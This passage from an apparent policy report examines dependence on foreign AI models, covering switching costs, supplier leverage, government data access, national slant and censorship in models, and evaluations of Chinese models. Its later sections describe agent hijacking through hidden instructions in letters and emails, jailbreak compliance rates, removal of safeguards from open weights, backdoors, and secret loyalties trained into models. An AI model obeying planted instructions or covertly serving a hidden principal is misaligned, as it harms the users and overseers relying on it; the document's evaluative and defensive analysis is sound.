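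These numbers probably understate the work for an institution like the ministry. In the cases people checked by hand, even the agent applications needed more than 200 lines. Lines of code also leave out testing, and a prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with the next. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes such failures in Tursio, a search product for businesses, as its developers moved through successive versions of OpenAI's GPT. The ministry would have to recheck thousands of medical answers before patients saw them.

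On the other hand, a customer who has to move every year gets practice at it. A cut-off would force the ministry to do suddenly what it would have had to do within months anyway. But developers used only about 4% of the moves to add a layer of software that makes it easier to swap models later.

Agents also make it harder to switch suppliers. Suppose the ministry's agent can open patient records, book appointments and send letters. Somebody had to connect it to the systems that handle each task, decide what it may do there and check that it does nothing else. The ministry would have to repeat most of that work with a new supplier, and the security work might take longer than the programming.

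People also adapt to a model. Staff learn which questions it answers badly and how to phrase a request. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study, treats the know-how a customer builds up with one family of models as a reason to stay with it. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that an assistant's memory of its user will bind people even more closely, because switching would mean starting again with an assistant that has no record of them. The argument is plausible but comes without measurements, and a rule that lets users export the memory would weaken it.

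The lower parts of the supply chain are probably the hardest to replace. Replacing a data centre costs far more than editing a few prompts. Chips, the software that runs on them, data centres and models also have to work together, and parts from different countries may not. Emily Weinstein of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, worries that poorer countries will adopt Chinese AI together with infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. Axios reports in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that she called this a possible "Huawei model on steroids", referring to the Chinese company whose cheap telecoms equipment many countries installed.

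For a simple service, switching can be easy. The German search engine Ecosia recently replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones that gave better results at half the cost, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetés érkezett, Európa súlyos csapdába sétál* (2026). Most AI services today may be more like Ecosia's than the ministry's, but they will become harder to move to another supplier as agents take on more of the work.

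### What a supplier gains without threats

A supplier gains from dependence even if it never makes a threat, most obviously through revenue. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, and that building applications on foreign models would give it a "big trade balance problem" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

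His estimate for AI is much larger. In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that the market could reach 10% of Europe's wage bill, or about €1 trillion a year, within a few years, according to Contrepoints' *Intelligence artificielle*. In June he gave the same figure but said three to four years, in a discussion published as *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026). He told The Economist that it could take five to ten years and that most of the money would go to American cloud companies if nothing changed, according to udn's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制*. He also expected the outflow to weaken the euro.

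Mensch's changing horizon suggests that his figure is a rough calculation, with 10% as a round guess at how much work companies will hand to AI. Investor.bg's *Страховете от AI доминацията на САЩ дават тласък на бизнеса* reports that the research firm IDC forecast in June 2025 that Europe would spend $144 billion on AI in 2028. That is about an eighth of Mensch's figure. IDC's forecast is old for such a fast-growing market and may count different things, but spending would still have to grow extraordinarily fast to reach Mensch's figure within his shortest horizon.

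Mensch has an obvious interest in a larger estimate because Mistral sells the European alternative he recommends, though that doesn't make him wrong. The company makes about 75% of its sales in Europe, hopes to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and has the French armed forces as a customer, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. Mensch told Fortune (2026) that the June suspension had been "a validation" of his warnings to customers.

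Even if Europe did spend €1 trillion, it wouldn't lose that much, because companies buy AI expecting to get back more than they spend, and some of the money would pay for electricity and staff in European data centres. Constantin notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is among those who see the bigger gains in using frontier AI. The loss that matters for leverage is the extra a supplier can charge because its customers have no alternative. With several good suppliers, that extra could be small even if total spending were large.

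Suppliers also gain some influence over technical standards. Programmers now let models write much of their code, and that code may favour the model maker's own products. In tests reported in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose Google's ecosystem in the first file of a project 75.6% of the time. When it did, later files in the project used Google's ecosystem about 90% of the time, even though they dealt with separate tasks. This was the strongest case and the models differed widely, so it shows only how lock-in could happen.

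A supplier's influence over standards can also make it easier for its customers to leave. OpenAI gained some influence when many other AI companies adopted its format for requests, but the shared format probably also helps explain why the simplest applications can switch suppliers with only six changed lines of code.

### Does usage data keep the leaders ahead?

People who use a model show its maker what they want and where its answers fail. The maker can train on this information, improve the model and attract more users, who produce more data. *Echo* (2026), which presents a method for training models on how users refine their output, claims that such data will become the main barrier to competitors. If so, every country that relies on a foreign model helps make that supplier's next model harder to match.

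*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a company's stock of useful data as growing with the number of answers it serves and losing some value each period because users start asking about other things. If usage stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, so the leader has a lasting advantage but doesn't necessarily pull further ahead. Whether several companies survive or one takes the whole market depends on how strongly data improves an AI model and how strongly a better model attracts users. The market tips to one company only above a certain threshold.

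Recent history fits the milder version better. Moonshot was founded only in 2023, yet its Kimi K3 is already close to the top of Arena's ranking. Ecosia's switch suggests that customers readily leave when a rival offers better value. But through distillation, a newcomer can benefit from the leader's usage data without having its users. If the leaders learn to prevent that, usage data could matter more than it has so far. A ministry can forbid training on its patients' questions in its contract, which protects their privacy and keeps the maker from gaining an advantage from that data.

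### What companies and governments can see

The provider of a closed model can see the text of each question, any attached documents, the account and the time. Encryption protects this data only on the way to the data centre, because the provider's machines normally have to decrypt it before the model can answer. If the customer uses an agent, the provider may also see the records and messages the agent opens. For a ministry, that could include whole patient files.

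The data a government can obtain from a provider depends first on what the provider keeps. If the company deletes users' questions immediately, an investigator can request little later, but if a rule requires it to keep them for 30 days, the investigator can request 30 days of questions.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Investigators who want the contents of messages or files generally need a warrant, so they must persuade a judge that they are likely to find evidence of a crime. The provider can object in court, but the act's own procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain. The court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the demand.

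Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and has repeatedly renewed, has given American intelligence agencies a broader power. They could require American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person, though a special court reviews the programme's rules. Section 702 matters more to a European ministry than the CLOUD Act does, because it doesn't require a criminal case.

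China's Data Security Law of 2021 adds to the duty to assist under the National Intelligence Law by requiring organisations and citizens to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Officials need approval under what the law calls strict procedures, but that approval comes from within the state, not from an independent court. The law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist reaches outside China, but a company with its staff and servers in Beijing would find it hard to refuse.

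The American system gives a provider more ways to resist, and American companies have used them publicly. This advantage protects foreigners less than it protects Americans, and the ministry would have to rely on the company to fight on its behalf. The ministry can't easily find out in either country whether anyone has looked.

Running an open-weight model on the ministry's own computers removes most of this exposure, whether the model came from California or Hangzhou. Mistral sells its software partly for this reason, and Mensch says customers such as Airbus can keep critical data on their own infrastructure. Where the computers are matters more than the maker's nationality. Some of Mistral's services run on American cloud companies' servers, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, and an American order could reach data there. A local model can also leak data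 if the ministry connects it to an outside search engine or lets it send error reports to the maker.

Running the model locally also limits the maker's leverage, because the maker can only threaten to withhold the next version. If the next version in the invented example would add €10 million a year to the benefits, losing it would cost the ministry at most €10 million in the first year, though the loss would grow with every version it missed. However, the ministry has to buy and maintain its own computers, and it still needs foreign chips.

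### Why a supplier may hold back

A cut-off also hurts the supplier. In the example, the company would lose €20 million in sales by cutting off the ministry, which is much less than the ministry's €50 million loss and almost nothing to a company with thousands of customers. Clayton and colleagues assume that punishing a single small firm costs the hegemon nothing. Cutting off a whole continent would hurt the supplier much more, because American AI companies need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres.

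The supplier loses more later, when other customers start to protect themselves. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' theory, the hegemon takes everything that countries gain from using its service, so each country does best to stop using it completely. They call this result stark, and their fuller theory predicts only a tendency in that direction. They conclude that a hegemon can increase its power by credibly promising to limit its threats, because the promise keeps customers in its network.

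Some evidence suggests that customers look for alternatives when their supply is restricted or seems at risk. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by doing more research at home. After the June suspension, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, Axios reports. Demand for Mistral's products had also grown with European fears of dependence on the United States.

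But the government would have to show the restraint, while the companies would lose most of the revenue. An administration facing what it considers a security emergency may accept that loss, or may not think about it at all. In the theory, a hegemon also tries to draw customers away from home-made substitutes, because these weaken its threats. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". That fits the theory, but a government that only wanted to sell more American AI would talk the same way.

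It is hard to tell how often suppliers use such leverage. When a customer gives in to a threat, the supplier does not have to carry it out, so the most effective threats may never become public. No government is known to have demanded a political favour in return for access to an AI model, but that is only weak evidence that none has tried.

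## Whether a model favours its maker's country

If a model's answers favour its supplier's country, that country can also gain from customers' dependence without demanding anything, even when customers run the model on their own computers. Such a slant would hardly matter for a service that answers questions about medicines, but it would matter more if schools used the model to explain a war or a foreign ministry used it to summarise a border dispute.

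A model may refuse to discuss something that embarrasses its maker's government, or it may answer but take that government's side. Users can see a refusal, but a slant often shows up only when researchers compare many answers.

### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports the most direct test. It compares two versions of seven open-weight models: a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, and a chat model, which has also had post-training. Three of the makers are Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). A slant learned from the text used in the first stage should already appear in the base model, while one introduced in post-training should appear only in the chat model.

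Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about a dispute between two countries and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other calls the intrusion deliberate. The model had to pick the country that had acted more justifiably. They swapped the order of the names and the countries' roles, so a model that preferred the first answer, or the defender, would not appear to favour a country. They ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

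The researchers also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this coherence test, which required the answers to flip in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. When they lowered the threshold to 50%, 75 scenarios passed and the effects stayed in the same direction.

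The researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. Dividing the probability of choosing China by the probability of choosing the other country gives the odds, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the score:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

A score of zero means even odds, and each additional point multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 2.7.

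Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. In English, its base model scored −0.15, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which is not statistically different from even. The chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. If there were only one pair of countries, the probability of choosing China would have gone from 46% to 95%. The difference between the two scores is 3.06, so post-training multiplied the odds about 21-fold. The paper's abstract gives the shift as 18-fold, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's final odds. The change is slightly larger because the base model started just below even.

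| Chinese model | Log-odds before post-training | Log-odds after | Odds for China after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 | 21 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.9 to 1 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.8 |

Of the four Chinese models, all but Yi moved towards China, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04 points. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as moving towards their maker's country or region.

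This count measures only how models treat China, so a Western model can count as siding with its maker without favouring its maker's country. The model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France in English (a score of −1.46) and slightly favoured it only when the researchers asked in French (+0.45). The Mistral figures are the least reliable, because in English the chat model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%.

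Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the same direction 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125), which is above the usual 5% threshold. A second test, which also uses the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. But Zhipu's base model behaved so unlike the others that the researchers suspect it had already received some post-training. Without it, the count would be five of six, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

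The Qwen result is harder to explain by chance or wording. It held when the researchers phrased the question in three other ways. When they used invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, so its ratings weren't based only on things China had done. In the version of the test used for this check, telling the model to be as neutral as possible reduced the odds from about 22:1 to 4:1.

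But the preference shrank a lot when Qwen explained its reasoning before answering. The odds at the point of answering fell to about 2.3 to 1, and Qwen chose China about half the time, because it tended to choose whichever country came second. Google's Gemma, and even Zhipu's GLM, turned much more sharply against China when they explained their reasoning first. People usually let a chat model write out an answer, so 18 to 1 probably overstates what a Qwen user would notice.

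All seven models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and all but Gemma date from 2023 or 2024, so frontier models may behave differently. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where a Chinese model's slant is likely to be strongest. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether Alibaba meant its model to favour China or whether the slant is a side effect of training for something else, and only a deliberate slant could be a betrayal in Baier's sense.

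### The text a model learns from

Training data can also produce a slant, although Bladon and Bent blame people rather than data in the title of their paper. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how a government's control of its own press affects models built elsewhere. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was only 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Just 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this material had spread by copying.

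To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial American models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models asked in the local language were more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media. The researchers note that this last result is only a correlation.

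These findings don't really contradict the Qwen result, because Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, while Bladon and Bent asked about disputes between states. Bladon and Bent also accept that a base model might have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which examines a model's internal activity rather than its answers, gives some support to this. In its test of Qwen 2.5's base model, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group.

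A country that buys an American model to avoid Beijing's influence may therefore still get a little of it, mostly when using the model in Chinese. The Chinese government doesn't need authority over the American company to have this influence. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far, but worry that states will now start to seek it.

### How models describe people and judge policies

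Asking a model for its political opinions is an unreliable way to find a slant, because small changes in wording can change the answer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made a more natural request, asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then showed each model each of its own descriptions in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive.

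American models writing in English assessed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly gave more favourable assessments of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of maker and language, which are hard to separate because the same model also gave different assessments in different languages.

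Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was warmer towards people associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was warmer towards those associated with national sovereignty. Of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen looked more international, while Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia. The "creators" in the title therefore include companies as well as countries, and perhaps a company's owner. Buyl and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the differences. They also refuse to call any of the models neutral, because they think neutrality depends on culture and ideology.

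In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found much less sign that models favour their maker's country. They gave four models two national accounts of the same historical event and asked which was correct. On 14 events involving the United States and China, each asked three times, a larger version of China's Qwen 2.5 chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%. It most often called both equally correct. Russia's GigaChat-Max chose the American account 71% of the time on the same events, and it also preferred American accounts to Soviet ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did favour its maker's country, choosing the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time.

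One explanation is that all four models learned from a lot of English text. The sample of events is small, but one of the four models is closely related to the one for which Bladon and Bent found their strongest result. The form of the question apparently matters a great deal.

Chupilkin's *Geopolitical alignment* (July 2026) tested something closer to government work. He asked four models to score two routine but plausible policies from 0 to 100: a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the sponsor named in the text changed, between the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. He ran each combination ten times, first asking only for a number and then for a short justification as well.

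| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
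| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The three American models rated the same policy lower when China or Russia backed it. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, gave the policy nearly the same rating whoever backed it. When it had to give reasons, however, it also rated the policy lower if the backer was Russia or China, its maker's own country. In their justifications, the models tended to treat Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance or security.

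Some of this may be good judgement. A system for reporting cyber incidents looks riskier if Russia sponsors it, and Chupilkin accepts that trust in a sponsor can be relevant. He objects that the model applies this judgement unprompted and doesn't show how much it affects the score. An Indonesian official comparing two customs systems might trust Beijing and Washington about equally, and a score alone would not reveal that the model had made a different assumption. The study tested only two policies, with ten runs per combination, so the exact numbers may not hold for other policies, prompts or versions of the models.

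Tests of newer models are scarcer. In September 2026, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov asked eight models, including Kimi K3 and GPT-5, to translate a recipe into the language of the user's "enemy" or "aggressor" without telling them which language that was (*We're Cooked!*). In many responses the models picked a language, most often Russian. The four Chinese models behaved much alike, but no model defaulted to the language of its own maker's country. Choosing a language isn't the same as taking a side, so the test is better evidence of shared habits than of loyalty.

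### Censorship in one language and not another

The evidence for censorship is clearer than the evidence for a general slant, partly because the Chinese government openly regulates what models may answer. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the Interim Measures, rules from August 2023 that cover politically sensitive output, and compares the result to China's censorship of social media. It also notes that developers have built many other models on Chinese open-weight ones, so a user may not know that a model has Chinese origins.

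*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. These differences narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the gap isn't due only to weaker technology.

How much of this a foreign user encounters depends on the language they use. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot had just released, and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. The figure in Chinese was similar to that of a DeepSeek model that CAISI calls the most censored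 Chinese model it has tested.

CAISI is part of a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, so it has a reason to make Chinese models look bad. But its finding that a Chinese model is relatively uncensored in three major languages is more believable because it doesn't help that cause. A health ministry in Chile would probably see little of the censorship, while a newspaper for Chinese speakers in Malaysia could see a lot. The 2025 figures may not apply to the models Moonshot has released since.

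### Can the slant be removed?

Defenders of Chinese open-weight models often reply that users can remove the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains why this is partly true of DeepSeek's R1. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as Tiananmen. Running the weights elsewhere avoids those filters, but post-training also built some censorship into the weights. Some developers have edited the weights and report that the model then answers sensitive questions with little loss of ability.

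These edits mainly target refusals, which are easy to recognise. A preference for one side in a border dispute is harder to find and so harder to remove. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be neutral, the preference weakened but did not disappear.

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company, reported that censorship did not carry over when it used a Chinese model to train another model. CTGT trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model from OpenAI, on finance tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. The training material contained nothing politically sensitive about China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the story, but its headline overstates the result, because CTGT did not remove censorship from a Chinese model.

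CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, under the username cgorlla. The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to mass famine, and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Comparing the two answers helps separate censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss terrible events. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 scores from people. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's answers about China differed from its other answers by about 45 points. The trained models stayed within one point of the American originals.

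A bank can probably use DeepSeek to teach GPT-OSS some finance without also passing on DeepSeek's politics. This wasn't quite obvious, though several forum readers thought it was because nothing in the finance data dealt with China. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had found that a model can pick up a teacher's traits even from lists of numbers. That effect seems to depend on the two models sharing an origin, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS don't. Gorlla says CTGT plans to repeat the test with Chinese teacher and student models, which is much more likely to show a transfer.

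CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells customised models to banks and other regulated businesses, and Gorlla complains that fear of inherited censorship has left such customers "stuck in paralysis". Albergotti notes that CTGT's current models don't use Chinese ones, so the interest is indirect. The company has published its prompts and code, so others can check the result.

Two later papers give reasons not to generalise from it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students inherited little of a hidden tendency to refuse when they trained only on text the teacher had written, but could inherit much more when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. *Imprinting* (2026) argues that even ordinary training material can shift a student's behaviour. Its students trained on correct answers to science and reasoning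 questions, with no harmful requests or refusals among them.

Albergotti adds that if people can easily strip out censorship, they can also strip out safeguards against hacking. A government that welcomes the removal of censorship from open-weight models has to accept that people can remove the safeguards too.

### Do slanted answers change people's views?

Several experiments have measured how AI models change what people think. In "Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views" (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to the worry about foreign models, since people were using a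 tool for a task and had not asked anyone to persuade them.

A model can be slanted without anyone intending it. For "Hidden Persuaders" (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a model. The models favoured Biden although nobody had told them to, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Models that try to persuade can have larger effects. For "Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues" (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 American election. They report that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. For "The Levers of Political Persuasion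 with Conversational AI" (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. When they recontacted some participants a month later, a little over a third of the effect remained.

These experiments show that talking with a model can change a person's views. They did not test whether an American or Chinese model changes how people in a third country see the United States or China. Participants also had to discuss the subject being studied, whereas most users of a health service or a coding assistant never bring up Taiwan.

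Claims about effects on whole societies are still conjecture. According to Gorlla, American officials fear that widespread use of Chinese models could gradually bring the country closer to Beijing's view of the world. Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study by Buyl and colleagues, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that effects that look small in isolation may become substantial at scale. Neither claim is based on measurements of public opinion in a country that adopted a foreign model.

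How far a model's slant shifts public opinion depends heavily on habits that nobody has measured. As a rough calculation, suppose one conversation moves a user by 4 points out of 100, a third of the effect lasts, and a tenth of the population has such a conversation. Average opinion would move by about 0.13 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The effect would be larger if people had these conversations every week and the shifts added up, or if journalists and teachers used the same model to write what everyone else reads. It would be smaller if users also consulted models with different slants.

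## What testing can show about a model made elsewhere

A national slant affects many answers, so researchers can usually find it by asking a model enough questions, but other faults may hardly ever appear. When officials call a foreign model unsafe, they can mean that criminals could easily misuse it, that somebody has sabotaged it, or that it secretly serves another country. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the tests governments have published mostly measure how easily people can misuse a model.

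### Weak safeguards, sabotage and secret loyalty

Suppose the health ministry's agent reads patients' letters, and one letter contains a hidden instruction to send other patients' files to a stranger. This kind of attack is called agent hijacking. If the agent obeys, its safeguards are weak, but any criminal could have written the letter, and the maker may not have been involved. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, describes hijacking as a growing risk for agents that read emails, websites and code from outside. Testers can measure models' vulnerability fairly easily by trying the same attacks on several models and counting how often each one obeys.

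Sabotage is harder to prove because it requires intent. A saboteur could make a model worse at everything, which ordinary tests of ability would probably detect. They could also plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. A tester would have to show that the model does harm under that condition and not in otherwise identical cases. Since training can also produce odd behaviour by accident, a convincing case would also need evidence of what people intended, such as training records, internal messages or a witness.

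A model with a secret loyalty might never do anything that looks harmful. It might just recommend one company's medicines a little too often. A tester could look for this by swapping the companies' names, as Bladon and Bent did with countries, and checking whether the same company keeps benefiting. The tester would also need to know what the maker had disclosed. If a company publishes a rule that its model must defend the government, that loyalty isn't secret, and customers can object or go elsewhere.

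### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Newer models have since replaced all seven. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Private benchmarks are harder to game because developers can't train their models on the questions, but outsiders can't check them.

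CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

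The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The narratives were therefore rare in English answers from both, but about twice as common in V3.1's.

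CAISI's tests of DeepSeek found weak safeguards and some political slant. Neither is evidence of sabotage, and DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety than its American rivals. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only one foreign company, and American models are also foreign to most of the world.

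The hijacking result matters more to the ministry than the jailbreak result, because a hijack lets an outsider act with whatever access the ministry has given its agent. A jailbreak lets a user get harmful answers, which anyone determined to misuse an open-weight model can get anyway by downloading it and removing the safeguards.

### What later tests found

CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, published in May 2026, covered only ability and cost. CAISI found the new model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind, which is a good reason for customers not to rely on a maker's own tests. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best.

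DeepSeek's safeguards apparently remained weak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but almost none once they attacked its safeguards. CNAS's August commentary *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards consistently weak. In one of CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

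But GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), did much better on hijacking. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones.

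GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software but stated no criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI reasonably counts that as a weakness, but a health ministry might find such a model more useful.

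The comparison isn't entirely like for like. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but used the American closed models through their makers' services, with the makers' extra filters on. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. A ministry running the weights itself would get roughly what CAISI tested and would have to add its own filters.

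Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, mainly to measure its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Chinese open-weight models have generally had weaker safeguards than American closed ones, but GLM-5.2 suggests that this depends on the company and the version. None of these evaluations reported a search for backdoors or secret loyalties.

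### Who could plant a secret loyalty

Researchers have only recently begun to treat secret loyalties as a separate problem. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls the person or organisation that benefits from such a loyalty the "principal", which could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, adds the condition that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose.

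A model's loyalty to its principal can be narrow or broad, both in when it applies and in what it leads the model to do. The model might favour its principal only in one rare situation, or look for opportunities in every conversation. It might have one fixed way of helping, or use its own judgement about what would help most. A ministry could perhaps tolerate a model that overrates one supplier in one kind of tender. A model that used its own judgement to help its principal in every task would be much more dangerous, because nobody could list in advance what it might do.

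In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in June that models were not yet capable enough for this broad kind of scheming but might be soon. But researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models, and tests limited to questioning the models failed to find them.

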